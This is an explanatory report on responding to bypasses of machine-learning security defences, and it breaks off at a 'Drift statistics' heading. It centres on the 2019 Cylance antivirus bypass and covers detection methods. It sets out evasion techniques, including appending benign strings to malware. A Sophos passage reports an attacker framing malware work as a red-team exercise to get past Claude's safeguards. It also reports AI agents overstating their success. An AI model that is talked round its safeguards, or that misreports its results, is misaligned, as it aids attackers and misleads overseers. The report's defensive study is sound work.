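# Incident response when security defences based on machine learning are bypassed

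## How model-based defences decide, and what counts as a bypass

A model-based defence is a security product, or part of one, that uses a trained machine-learning model to decide whether to block or allow an input. Antivirus software, phishing filters and the face checks that some agencies use to verify identity all contain such models. Vendors adopted these models because a list of known threats cannot include a malicious program written this morning. A model trained on millions of earlier files can often recognise the new program by its resemblance to old ones.

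Because the model relies on resemblance, an attacker may be able to get a harmful input past it by changing the properties it measures while keeping the harmful function. The people who run the defence then have to detect the failure, limit the damage, repair the model and warn others who depend on it. Security teams call this work incident response, and for a model it differs in several ways from the response to broken software.

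### From a file to a verdict

Commercial vendors publish little about how their products assess a Windows program that arrives as an email attachment, but a public research system shows the steps. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on more than 3.2 million files, the code that measures them, and models trained on the measurements.

A parser first reads the file's structure without running the file. The code then computes features, which are measurable properties of the input, such as the file's size, how random its bytes are, the details of its digital signature, and the presence of 76 kinds of text string. Another 88 features record the parser's errors and warnings, because malicious files often do not parse correctly. The result for each Windows program is a row of 2,568 numbers. If parsing fails, the code uses a smaller set of features, mainly byte statistics and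 text strings. The model uses only these numbers, not the program's behaviour when run.

The detection model in EMBER2024 is a collection of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of tests on the features, and each path through it ends in a small positive or negative number. The model adds up the 500 numbers, t₁ to t₅₀₀, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(t₁ + t₂ + … + t₅₀₀))

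The product blocks anything that scores above a set threshold. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used an older EMBER model with a threshold of 0.871, so a file scoring 0.88 counts as malware and one scoring 0.86 does not. The user sees no sign that the second file came close. A threshold's false alarm rate is known only for the model version it was measured on. Košťál and Jureček took theirs from tests of the 2017 version, where it kept false alarms below 0.1%, and they warn that it may not do so for the 2018 version they ran.

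A false positive is a harmless input that the product blocks, and a false negative is a malicious input that it allows. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. For example, the EMBER2024 model catches 94.48% of malicious test files when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones.

Commercial products seldom rely on the model's score alone. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026), in *FDM*, describe a typical arrangement for protecting office computers. A scanner on the machine first compares the file with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, and quarantines any match. A file without a match goes to a local model that scores its behaviour. If the score exceeds a threshold, the machine uploads the sample to the vendor's cloud, where automated tools extract a fuller set of features and help human analysts identify new threats.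 The vendor uses confirmed threats to create new signatures and update the model, then sends both to every protected machine.

Products may supplement the model with hand-written rules that look for suspicious characteristics, behaviour monitoring that watches what a program does once it runs, and reputation services that record how long and how widely a file or its publisher has been in circulation. Any of these may overrule the model. For example, a product can allow a file with a high score because a trusted publisher signed it, or block a file with a low score because it tries to encrypt a whole disk.

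In the pipeline that Vhito and colleagues describe, the score computed on the local machine determines which unfamiliar files are sent to the vendor. If an attacker shapes a file to score low, it is neither blocked nor sent to the vendor as a sample to learn from, a weakness that matters later in the response.

### Evasion, bypass and their lookalikes

Evasion means shaping an input so that a trained model misjudges it, without changing the model. A bypass is an evasion that gets past the whole product. Research papers mostly report evasion. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, object that the field tests models in isolation and assumes attackers have unlimited access to them, although a deployed model is a small part of a system with other controls.

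Altered malware can evade a single model far more easily than it evades leading antivirus products. Košťál and Jureček used automated tools to produce altered copies of real malware. In one collection, the older EMBER model had flagged 18,750 files before alteration and missed 18,441 of them (98.4%) afterwards. The researchers then submitted altered files to VirusTotal, which scans uploads with about 70 antivirus engines. Most of the ten leading products there resisted the alterations, but some of the other engines missed altered files fairly consistently.

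Earlier results that Košťál and Jureček review differ widely on how often commercial products can be evaded. One tool fooled EMBER in 53.84% of its developers' trials but commercial engines in only 2.31%, while another got past two commercial products in more than 92% of trials. The VirusTotal results also do not establish what would happen at a customer's site. Engines on VirusTotal may run without the cloud analysis that paying customers receive, so the full product might catch more. Košťál and Jureček also did not check that the altered files still worked, and an undetected file that can no longer do harm is not a meaningful bypass.

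A malicious file that gets through a complete product may be an ordinary miss rather than evasion. An ordinary miss is a malicious input that the model passes even though nobody designed it to fool the model. At the setting given above, the EMBER2024 model misses about one malicious test file in eighteen, and those files cannot have been designed to fool it because they were written before it existed.

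Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that no engine on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged a month or more later. They call these files evasive, but a clean result from 70 engines does not show whether the author tried to evade models, tried to evade signatures, or simply wrote something new.

Drift is a gradual fall in accuracy that occurs because inputs have changed since the model was trained. Košťál and Jureček report that the 2018 EMBER model flagged 42.1% of files in a collection of unaltered malware, while the 2024 model flagged 97.6% of the same collection. The two models differ in their features as well as their age. Over shorter periods the decline can be slight. Joyce and colleagues tested their model on files from the 12 weeks after its training data ended and found that it still performed well, except against malware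 families absent from the training data.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes evasion, which happens after a model is deployed, from poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data or the model itself during training. In one experiment by Košťál and Jureček, wrongly labelled samples that made up only 0.5% of the training data raised the share of altered malware that passed the retrained classifier from 26.1% to 92.8%. This matters to responders because a vendor that retrains on samples collected during an incident is using data that an attacker may have supplied.

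When an input gets through because of a misconfiguration, the model might well have caught it if the product had been running as intended. An administrator may have excluded a folder from scanning, or left the product in a mode that records threats without blocking them. Misconfiguration can also help an attacker evade the model later. Eykholt and colleagues describe how a badly configured server at Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, exposed source code and credentials that an intruder could have used to download details of its models and work on evasions in private.

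An attacker may also switch the product off. ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of intruders' techniques from the US non-profit MITRE, filed both this and evasion under "Defense Evasion" until version 19, in April 2026, split the category in two (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Evading a model now belongs under "Stealth", which covers concealment that leaves the defensive systems intact, according to MITRE's *Stealth* entry. Switching the product off belongs under "Defense Impairment", which MITRE defines as direct interference with security tools. An incident report from before the split that is labelled only "defense evasion" may describe either, so responders who consult old cases have to check what the attacker did.

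### Why a bypass is unlike a software exploit

Security tools contain programming errors that attackers exploit. MITRE's *Exploitation for Defense Impairment* describes the usual pattern, in which the attacker uses an error to run their own code, often to weaken or disable protection. A model bypass doesn't require a programming error. The parser can read the file, the model can compute a score, and the tool can compare that score with the threshold, all as specified, and a malicious file can still score below the threshold.

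A bypass usually triggers no alert. A crashed or disabled antivirus service leaves traces, such as an error report or a machine that stops checking in. After a bypass, the log records only that the product examined a file and allowed it, and the entry looks like those for thousands of harmless files. Some products don't log allowed files.

Customers of one vendor commonly run the same model, so an attacker who gets past it on a test machine can expect the method to work against other customers, unless local settings or other layers of defence stop it. The method may also work against other vendors' products. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker trains a substitute model, finds inputs that fool it and then uses them against the real target. The 2.31% figure above shows that such transfer is far from guaranteed.

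Finally, there may be no single line of code to patch. In a March 2020 note, CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed the weakness to the training algorithm and said it knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended ordinary defence in depth and adversarial training, which means adding manipulated examples with their correct labels to the training data. Adversarial training makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. The note covers neural networks trained by gradient descent, a standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors. It does not cover decision trees like EMBER's, but altered files got past those too, so the problem is not limited to neural networks. People disagree about whether such a weakness formally counts as a vulnerability, and the answer affects how it is disclosed.

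### Who can see the failure, and who can change the model

Four parties usually have a part in the response, and none of them has the whole picture.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, its features and training data; whatever data customers' machines send back | The model, the signatures and the cloud verdicts, for all customers at once |
| Customer | Its own machines, logs and losses; often the verdict without the score or the reasons for it | Local settings and block lists; which machines stay connected; its other defences |
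| Finder (a researcher or another outsider who discovers the bypass) | The inputs it tried and the product's answers | Nothing in the product; only whom to tell, and when |
| Coordinating body | What finders and vendors report to it | Nothing in the product; contacts between the parties, timing, public notices |

How much outsiders can learn about a model varies from case to case. People who find a bypass sometimes see more than the model's verdict. Eykholt and colleagues describe how the email security company Proofpoint put its model's scores in the headers of scanned messages, which let researchers build a working imitation of the model. Coordinating bodies sometimes lack information they need. CERT/CC complained in its note that vendors tend not to disclose which algorithms they use. It notified no vendor because the note described a type of algorithm rather than a particular product.

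Many customers also hire an outside company to monitor their systems. Such a provider may detect malicious activity sooner than any one organisation could, because it can compare events across its customers, according to NIST's current guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The guide recommends that contracts state who may act, for instance by shutting down a service immediately.

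The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry document, includes a sample division of duties in which the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and a machine-learning engineer carries it out. This division is awkward for model-based defences that a company buys, such as antivirus software, because the commander is on the company's staff but the engineer works for the vendor.

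### The response stages, and two incidents at once

The guide by Nelson and colleagues, Special Publication 800-61 revision 3, divides incident response into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which means setting policy, understanding the risks and putting safeguards in place. The response itself consists of Detect (finding and analysing possible attacks), Respond (acting on a confirmed incident) and Recover (restoring what it affected). The previous edition, from 2012, described a cycle in which lessons came at the end. The new edition has teams share lessons throughout, because recovery now often takes weeks or months and other teams cannot wait that long. The Coalition for Secure AI adapts the functions to AI systems. Respond then includes swapping in an earlier, safe copy of a model, and Recover includes retraining from a trusted baseline and testing the result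 before it goes live.

These stages assume one incident with one owner, but a bypass usually involves two. The customer has an intrusion, such as malware on a machine, a stolen password or a fraudulent account, and the vendor has a blind spot, meaning inputs that its model misjudges. NIST's guide defines an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or systems, or that breaks law or policy. The intrusion clearly meets this definition. The blind spot fits it less well because nobody has broken into the vendor, but once an attacker has a working method, the vendor's other customers are in imminent jeopardy.

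The customer's incident and the vendor's incident can start and end at different times. A customer can clean every machine and still be exposed to the same bypass method. Even after the vendor ships a better model, the intruder may still be inside the customer's network with a stolen password. The vendor's incident can also come first, as when researchers found a universal bypass for the malware model of the antivirus company Cylance.

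## One bypass from disclosure to patch: Cylance in 2019

Cylance, a BlackBerry subsidiary, sold an antivirus product for companies called CylancePROTECT and a home edition called Smart Antivirus. In July 2019 two researchers showed that they could make its model classify most known malware as safe, and they published their findings before telling the company. Cylance's incident therefore began with a public disclosure, with no known intrusion at any customer. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques and cases involving AI systems, lists the case as an exercise rather than an incident.

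Cylance relied on its model more than most rivals did. Its chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, said the product also contained signatures and hand-written rules but the model took precedence, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). The company retrained the model only about every six months and advertised that the product did not need an update for each new piece of malware.

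### What went wrong in the model

The researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber, described how the model worked in Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019). A parser turned each Windows program into 7,000 feature values. Three tables of learned weights then reduced those values to 256 numbers, then to another 256, and finally to one:

score = f(C · f(B · f(A · x)))

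Here x is the list of 7,000 values, A, B and C are the tables of weights, and f is a function that keeps each result within a fixed range. The product displayed the score on a scale from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless. The EMBER scale runs in the opposite direction.

Many of the 7,000 values depended on pieces of text inside the file. Anyone can add text to a program without changing what it does, and the calculation did not distinguish text the program used from text someone had added. Some text counted so heavily towards a harmless verdict that enough of it outweighed every sign of malice. Skylight took such text from a popular game and added it to a copy of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, whose score rose from −852 to +999.

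The researchers had found the game through the product's allow-list. After the model scored a file, the allow-list mechanism compared it with stored profiles of a few dozen program families and could overrule the score if the match was close. Skylight guessed that Cylance had listed the game to stop false positives, and that later retraining had biased the model in favour of anything resembling it. Permeh conceded to Vice that the company might have "overestimated the goodness" of what the model learned from harmless files.

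According to Skylight, the added text worked on the main model, so deleting the game from the allow-list would probably not have removed the weakness. Its researchers considered imitating an allow-listed program but dropped the idea because a close match depended on thousands of features. Later summaries nevertheless tend to blame the allow-list. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023), for instance, describes the added text as text that the allow-list used.

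### 18 July: publication without notice

Skylight published on Thursday 18 July. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, the bypass and the write-up had taken about a week. He explained that the two men gave no advance notice because they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". He added that their subject was the idea of relying on AI alone, and that Cylance happened to be the product they could easily obtain. They withheld the name of the game so that the company could repair the model before attackers used the method, and supplied the technical details after publication.

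Neither of Ashkenazy's reasons explains what harm a private warning would have done. Attackers could learn from the post that an easy, general method existed and roughly what kind of weakness it used, while Permeh could tell Vice only that retraining should be quick once he knew the details. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the disclosure "completely irresponsible", which is harsh given what Skylight held back. But Cylance repaired its cloud service within three days of hearing about the problem, so even a few days' notice might have let it do so before anyone else knew.

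### 18 to 21 July: confirmation and repair

Within hours, Cylance called the finding an "unvalidated potential bypass" and said the researchers might have misconfigured the product, according to a statement preserved in a shareholders' forum thread, *The BBRY Café* (2019). By the next morning, BlackBerry (2019) had confirmed the problem and promised all customers running current versions an automatic hotfix "in the next few days". SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware* dates that confirmation to the 18th itself.

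Cylance was right to comment before it had all the facts, because customers could already read about the bypass and the company made clear what it had not yet checked. Its guess about misconfiguration was wrong. It also promised a hotfix but left customers on older versions without an answer.

On Sunday 21 July BlackBerry (2019) announced a three-part fix. Engineers had added checks to the parser to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score, though such checks catch only the kinds of tampering that engineers anticipated. They had also changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, which should hamper an attacker who copies text from another program. Finally, they had removed the features most open to tampering. Attackers can no longer exploit those features, but the model also loses any legitimate evidence they provided.

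Ashkenazy had doubted that a real repair could come quickly. He told SearchSecurity that Cylance could soon block the particular text, which attackers would easily get around, but that removing the bias would require different features, retraining and rigorous validation. He also pointed out to Vice that the bias existed because games had been causing false positives. The announced repair went well beyond a block list. However, BlackBerry's announcement gave no detection or false positive rates for the repaired model, so outsiders could not judge how three days' work had affected its accuracy.

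Cylance delivered the repair in two steps. By 21 July it had fixed the scoring that ran in its cloud, and the new agent, the software on customers' own machines, was due "in the next few days". This order was sensible because a vendor can change its own servers at once, whereas a hurried agent update can disrupt every machine that installs it. But Cylance was premature in calling the announcement a "resolution", because machines that scored files locally presumably still ran the old model.

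Customers also needed to know what to do while they waited, but neither of BlackBerry's statements included instructions. A notice for resellers, Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, advised restricting administrator privileges, installing the latest versions, and setting two other parts of the product, memory protection and script control, to block threats. Every customer could have used that advice on the first day, particularly those who had left these protections in alert-only mode.

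### The dispute over scope

In its statement of 21 July BlackBerry also rejected Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass", saying that the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The two companies understood "universal" differently. Skylight meant that one simple treatment worked on almost any malicious program, whereas its earlier bypasses of such products had taken time and expertise for each file. BlackBerry objected that the product had other layers, including memory defence, script control and device control.

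Skylight's researchers also ran altered malware on virtual machines protected by the product, and nothing stopped it. For those files and that configuration, they had therefore bypassed the whole product, not just its model. Their test does not show what would have happened at a customer that had set every optional protection to block.

The parties also disagreed about how often the method worked. Skylight reported success with all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019, then tested 384 malicious files from online collections. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* put the success rate on those files at over 83%, and Vice put it at about 84%. Both figures fit a single result of 321 or 322 files. When Skylight added more of the harmless text, the rate rose to 88.54% (340 files), which the firm's summary described as "close to 90%". Two weeks later,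 CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) cited a reported rate of about 85% and a rate of 50% from Cylance's internal tests.

The figures from 83% to 90% therefore differ mainly in rounding and in how much text the researchers added. The 50% figure is harder to reconcile because Cylance did not publish its method. Its testers may have chosen different malware, added less text, or let other layers of the product block files. They may have used a stricter standard for success, such as a score that clears the blocking threshold with the product's usual settings. CERT/CC called the figure a "bypass creation success rate", so Cylance could have counted attempts rather than files.

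CERT/CC judged that an attacker could find a successful bypass with little effort at either rate. Anyone with a copy of the product could test altered files in private and use only those that passed. The bypass's 50% success rate in the vendor's own tests is hard to reconcile with the vendor's public claim that the model failed only "in limited circumstances".

### 1 August: the CERT/CC note

CERT/CC published its note, VU#489481, two weeks after the disclosure and without a CVE identifier, the usual label for a software flaw. It warned that even unsophisticated attackers could disguise any malicious program they had. It said the patch should stop the specific text Skylight had used and make similar bypasses harder to find.

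CERT/CC did not expect the patch to end the problem. It regarded the model's reliance on specific details as an example of a common weakness in machine learning. Cylance had removed only the features it considered "most susceptible to tampering", and CERT/CC wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". CERT/CC argued by analogy, because Cylance's model was a neural network and researchers had already deceived similar networks in face recognition and in the vision systems of self-driving cars.

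CERT/CC acknowledged a gap in the analogy. A program file must keep a valid structure to run, and CERT/CC knew of no public evidence on whether this requirement restricts an attacker. It did cite some evidence that deception remained fairly easy in network traffic, which also has a fixed structure.

CERT/CC advised customers to apply the patch and keep other defences in place, because it was unclear whether the patch covered all similarly easy bypass methods. For example, an email server, a web proxy or a network intrusion detection system could check a downloaded file separately. Developers of security products should keep using signatures and rules alongside their models, and test those models with published attack tools. CERT/CC expected Skylight's way of recovering features to work on other vendors' products too.

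This was the best advice customers received, because it did not depend on the model being right next time. The guidance on patching was less exact. CERT/CC said that products that had connected to Cylance's services since 21 July should have applied the patch silently, but the new agent had not yet gone out on that date, and the note gave no version number for customers to check. CERT/CC also published Cylance's statement that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. That can be true of Skylight's method, but not of the broader weakness CERT/CC described on the same page.

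On 2 August CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, passed the warning on with a serious error. *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), as first emailed, said that a remote attacker could "take control of an affected system". By itself, a bypass only lets through malware that the attacker still has to deliver and run. CISA later corrected the alert to refer to bypassing detection. Customers who acted on the first version could have looked for a hijacked antivirus service instead of malware that the product had allowed.

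### September: home users and an outside test

Skylight presented its work at BSides Sydney on 7 September and released the material it had withheld, including the name of the game and the text itself. It reported the same day that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that it had fixed the enterprise edition, but they could not verify this. MITRE ATLAS dates the case to 7 September, so a responder who relies on ATLAS alone will date the disclosure seven weeks too late.

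If Skylight was right, home users had been exposed for those seven weeks, and CERT/CC's assurance about silent patching did not hold for them. BlackBerry's July statements had named only CylancePROTECT. A vendor can reasonably fix the business product first, but it should tell its other customers that their product is still unpatched, especially when few of them have a second layer of defence. Skylight's release of ready-made bypass material is harder to defend than its original publication, because by its own account the bypass still worked on the home product.

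BlackBerry made a better decision that month when it published the results of an outside test. Its *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) recounts that BlackBerry asked SE Labs, an independent testing firm, to check the repair. SE Labs used Skylight's techniques, and others that attackers could plausibly try, to alter samples of widespread, damaging malware. The updated CylancePROTECT detected every variation.

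The test is good evidence that Skylight's original method no longer worked on the enterprise edition, but weaker evidence about new methods. BlackBerry's summary did not give the number of files or the false positive rate, and it did not describe any attempt to work around the three new protections specifically. The test therefore did not resolve CERT/CC's doubts about the remaining features. The published results also did not cover the home edition.

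Raff and colleagues later reviewed eight well-known attacks on machine-learning systems and concluded that ordinary precautions would have been enough in many of them. They treated Cylance as an exception because antivirus companies sell to home users, so anyone can obtain a copy to study. In their view, making the model harder to fool was one of the only viable remedies. They also noted that Skylight had rediscovered an old attack on spam filters that adds innocent words to a message. Researchers had described it by 2005, and some had since proposed defences, so Cylance could have tested for the weakness before selling the product.

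### The product since 2019

BlackBerry has since stopped taking new orders for the home edition through its online shop, according to its *Cylance Smart Antivirus Support*. SecurityBrief's *Arctic Wolf finalises acquisition of BlackBerry's Cylance* (2025) reported that BlackBerry completed the sale of Cylance to the security company Arctic Wolf in February 2025. The agreed price was $160 million in cash, subject to adjustments, plus about 5.5 million shares, according to Digiworld's *Arctic Wolf to acquire Cylance*. BlackBerry had paid $1.4 billion for Cylance. The sale came more than five years after the bypass, and the lower price is not evidence that the bypass caused the loss.

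In April 2025, Arctic Wolf renamed CylancePROTECT to Aurora Protect and let customers keep their installed agents (Arctic Wolf, *Aurora Endpoint Security console and platform services release notes*). That November, it announced plans to add ransomware prevention and rollback to the wider product line (Arctic Wolf, 2025). Evasion remains a problem across the industry. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported an average evasion rate of 83.78% against 11 commercial antivirus products, although most of the detections it studied depended on small, fixed patterns in files.

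## Noticing that a model has been fooled

Cylance did not have to discover the bypass itself, because Skylight published it. A criminal with the same method would have kept it secret, and the model would have given no warning. Even the score may not reveal a bypass, since Skylight's altered copy of Mimikatz came within a point of the most harmless score possible.

Defenders therefore need evidence from outside the model. It can come from another layer of defence, a human reviewer, the investigation of an intrusion, an attacker's test runs, statistics about the inputs as a whole, or a report from someone outside the organisation. Each source misses some bypasses, and most depend on records begun before the attack.

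### Disagreement between layers

Suppose a file passes the antivirus model, and an hour later the behaviour monitor stops it from encrypting a disk. The security team may close the alert because the attack failed, but the model still allowed a malicious file, and another machine may not have the monitor switched on. Finding such conflicts between components takes little beyond staff time, because both components already run. Staff have to combine verdicts from different products and review the conflicts, many of which are false alarms from the stricter component.

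In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked whether criminals use the mathematical attacks that are common in the research literature. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of such attacks. They then obtained data from a well-known security company whose detector used deep learning to recognise phishing pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave some 9,000 phishing pages scores close to the boundary between blocking and allowing, so the company's experts had to sort them by hand.

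Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of these pages just differed from anything in the training data. They picked out 100 of the rest that appeared to use evasive tricks, all simple and decades old. MITRE's record of the case lists 25 pages that restyled the company's name, 23 with a blurred logo and 20 with a cropped one, along with eight less common changes. The counts add up to 147, so some pages must have combined several changes.

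The detector contained several image models, each detecting a different sign of phishing, such as a login form or resemblance to a known brand. The phishers' altered logos fooled the model that compared pages with known brands, but according to MITRE, the other components still flagged the pages.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) refers to more than 9,000 false negatives, but the original researchers said only that the detector was "uncertain" about those pages. The distinction matters when counting failures, but users may still be able to open a page that has been flagged. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar detector at a company it calls Sigma. The detector blocked pages with high scores, allowed those with low scores, and queued the rest for human review. Users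 could open the queued pages in the meantime, so the review helped Sigma find failures but did not prevent them.

The 100 pages are weaker evidence about how often phishers set out to fool models. A blurred logo may be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy, and Draganovic and colleagues found that most of the phishing pages in Sigma's queue were poorly made. The 9,000 uncertain pages also don't show how many other phishing pages the detector confidently allowed, because those never reached a reviewer.

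Two layers that share a weakness also won't disagree when an attacker exploits it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found that altered images that fooled one detector could also fool others. Similarly, two detectors that identify brands by their logos would both fail on a page with no logo, because neither could tell which company's web address to check. A second layer is more useful if it measures something different, such as the age of the web address or what a program does once it runs.

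### Reviewing samples by hand

Human review can find a bypass that every automated layer missed, but evasive inputs are usually so rare that reviewers would have to look at an enormous number of files. If a share p of allowed files is evasive and reviewers examine n files chosen at random, their chance of seeing at least one evasive file is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one evasive file, analysts would need to review about 3/p randomly chosen allowed files, where p is the fraction of allowed files that are evasive. If 1 in 100,000 is evasive, they would need to review about 300,000 files. At five minutes per file, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years for one full-time analyst.

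A second detector can make it practical to find files that fooled the first. Suppose a product allows ten million files a day, of which 100 are evasive. A second detector examines the same files, flags half of the evasive ones, and wrongly flags about 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces roughly 10,000 disagreements, 50 of which involve evasive files, or 1 in 200. Reviewers who sample these disagreements at random need to check only about 600 files to have a 95% chance of seeing an evasive one. At five minutes per file, that takes 50 hours.

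The other 50 evasive files fooled both detectors, so reviewing disagreements will not find them. A team should therefore reserve some of its time for reviewing allowed files chosen at random. A small sample can reveal a common bypass but not a rare one. Reviewing 3,000 such files gives a 95% chance of finding a method that accounts for 1 in 1,000 allowed files.

Many teams prefer to review borderline scores, as both phishing companies did. This is a sensible way to find inputs that confuse the model, and Sigma also used the reviewed pages to build better detectors. But reviewing 9,000 pages a month would take 150 hours, even at one minute each. It would also have missed Skylight's copy of Mimikatz, which the model scored as almost perfectly harmless.

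These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every evasive file they see. If they recognise only half, they need twice as many reviews. An analyst who glances at the properties that misled the model is likely to make the same mistake. Running the file on an isolated machine and watching what it does will catch more evasive files but take longer.

### Tracing an intrusion back to an allowed input

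Sometimes the first sign is the damage, such as an encrypted server or money sent to a fraudster. Investigators then work backwards to the first malicious input and check the logs to see how the defence handled it. If the defence examined the input and allowed it, the model may have been at fault. If the defence never examined it, the cause is more likely a misconfiguration.

Evidence from an incident investigation is stronger than a drift alarm or an odd query because it shows that an input got past the model and caused real harm. It is also the most expensive, since the organisation pays for the investigation as well as the damage. Investigators may be unable to trace the harm back to that input, because intruders delete their files and some products keep no record of what they allowed. They may also stop too soon. Management may accept a report that gives the cause as "phishing email"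 without anyone asking why the mail filter let the message in. Every investigation should cover why the defence failed to stop the attack.

Tracing a bypass can take a long time even when the method is crude. MITRE describes a man who filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021. He got past identity checks by the company ID.me with forged licences that showed him in wigs, and wore the same wigs in his selfies. The state paid out at least $3.4 million. ID.me and the state's employment department eventually identified the fraud, but each accepted selfie had looked like a successful check when it came in.

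### Repeated, nearly identical queries

An attacker without access to a model's internals may have to learn by trial and error, submitting many versions of one input and checking each result. Defenders may be able to detect the attack from the series of similar submissions, even if each one looks unremarkable by itself.

Researchers have built stateful detectors to catch such series. These detectors store information about earlier queries, whereas the model evaluates each input alone. The detector reduces every input to a compact fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of recent queries. If too many are nearly the same, it raises an alarm or suspends the account. Early versions worked well against the attacks of the time. Other researchers later defeated several of them by making successive queries less alike and by using the detector's reactions to learn how much variation was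 needed to avoid detection. A stateful detector therefore makes an attack harder, but an attacker who knows about it can adapt.

The approach has drawbacks for the defender too. The service has to store a history of what people submitted, which is sensitive when the inputs are emails or faces. Harmless inputs also arrive in near-identical series, for example when a company sends a newsletter to 50,000 people or a developer scans a new build of the same program every night.

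MITRE recommends watching for suspicious query patterns and limiting how many queries each user, device or account may make. It warns that attackers can spread their queries over several accounts, and that limits may not help against attacks that need few queries or use an offline copy of the model. The researchers who bypassed Cylance's product, for instance, had their own copy of it, so a query monitor in the vendor's cloud could have missed much of their work.

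A skilled attacker may need very few queries to fool a model. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an automated search. Spread over a month, 320 queries come to fewer than 11 a day. The third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winning team was the last, so an attacker who takes longer may be able to use fewer queries and be less noticeable.

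Some attackers make no queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that the most practical attacks on models that detect network intrusions are simple changes made blindly. Outsiders cannot normally query such a model, so there is no series of queries to detect.

Query monitoring is still worthwhile where attackers have to use the vendor's own service. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the first layers of Facebook's spam defence are there to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, which makes it harder for a spammer to work out what caused it.

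People can spot repetition without a special detector. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had submitted many variants to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. According to MITRE, the variants' code was 74% to 98% similar, and all had the same compilation time. A tool had generated them from one original, and some did not run. MITRE classes the case as poisoning, so a burst of similar files does not necessarily mean someone is testing a way past the model.

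### Attackers' test machines

Attackers also test their malware on machines that run the real product. If such a machine is connected to the vendor, it sends back the same telemetry (routine technical data) as any customer's computer. In May 2026 the security company Sophos found a criminal laboratory through this telemetry.

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes how an unfamiliar machine appeared in a customer's tenant, which is the customer's section of the Sophos management system. The machine then set off alerts for malicious files in a folder named "test". Analysts traced the files to a code repository and found a system for developing malware and testing it against Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft endpoint products, which protect individual computers.

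Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who used around a dozen AI agents, coordinated through a commercial coding assistant, to write and test malware. The attacker ran test programs on several virtual machines, including a control machine without endpoint security software. The AI agents produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 evasion techniques, and reduced weeks of manual work to days. Humans still reviewed the results and directed the next round. One agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Sophos thinks the attacker presented the project as a red-team exercise, an authorised test of a company's defences, to get round Claude's safeguards.

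How well the malware worked is uncertain. The agents at first reported many failures and later almost universal success, but Sophos found that the laboratory's own test records did not necessarily support the later claim. The company also did not separate techniques aimed at trained models from those aimed at signatures or behaviour rules, so it is unclear how many of the 70 were evasions of a model. Still, Sophos reports that the same operator went on to use the results to deploy ransomware and steal data.

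Defenders can exploit a dilemma the attacker faced. Testing against the full product, including its cloud analysis, requires a connection to the vendor, which exposes the test machine. Disconnecting the machine hides the testing but makes the results less reliable. In this case, however, the alerts came from files that the product caught. If every file had passed, the only clue would have been the unfamiliar machine.

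Following up such clues takes skilled staff. Unfamiliar machines appear whenever a company buys laptops, and legitimate testers also keep folders of malware, so analysts often have to ask the customer. Labels in a case-management system are a poor substitute for this work. When Sophos reviewed a year of cases up to June 2026, it confirmed malicious use of AI in only 34 of the 86 cases tagged for it. The evasion laboratory was not among the tagged cases, and analysts found it through their own investigations.

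### Drift statistics

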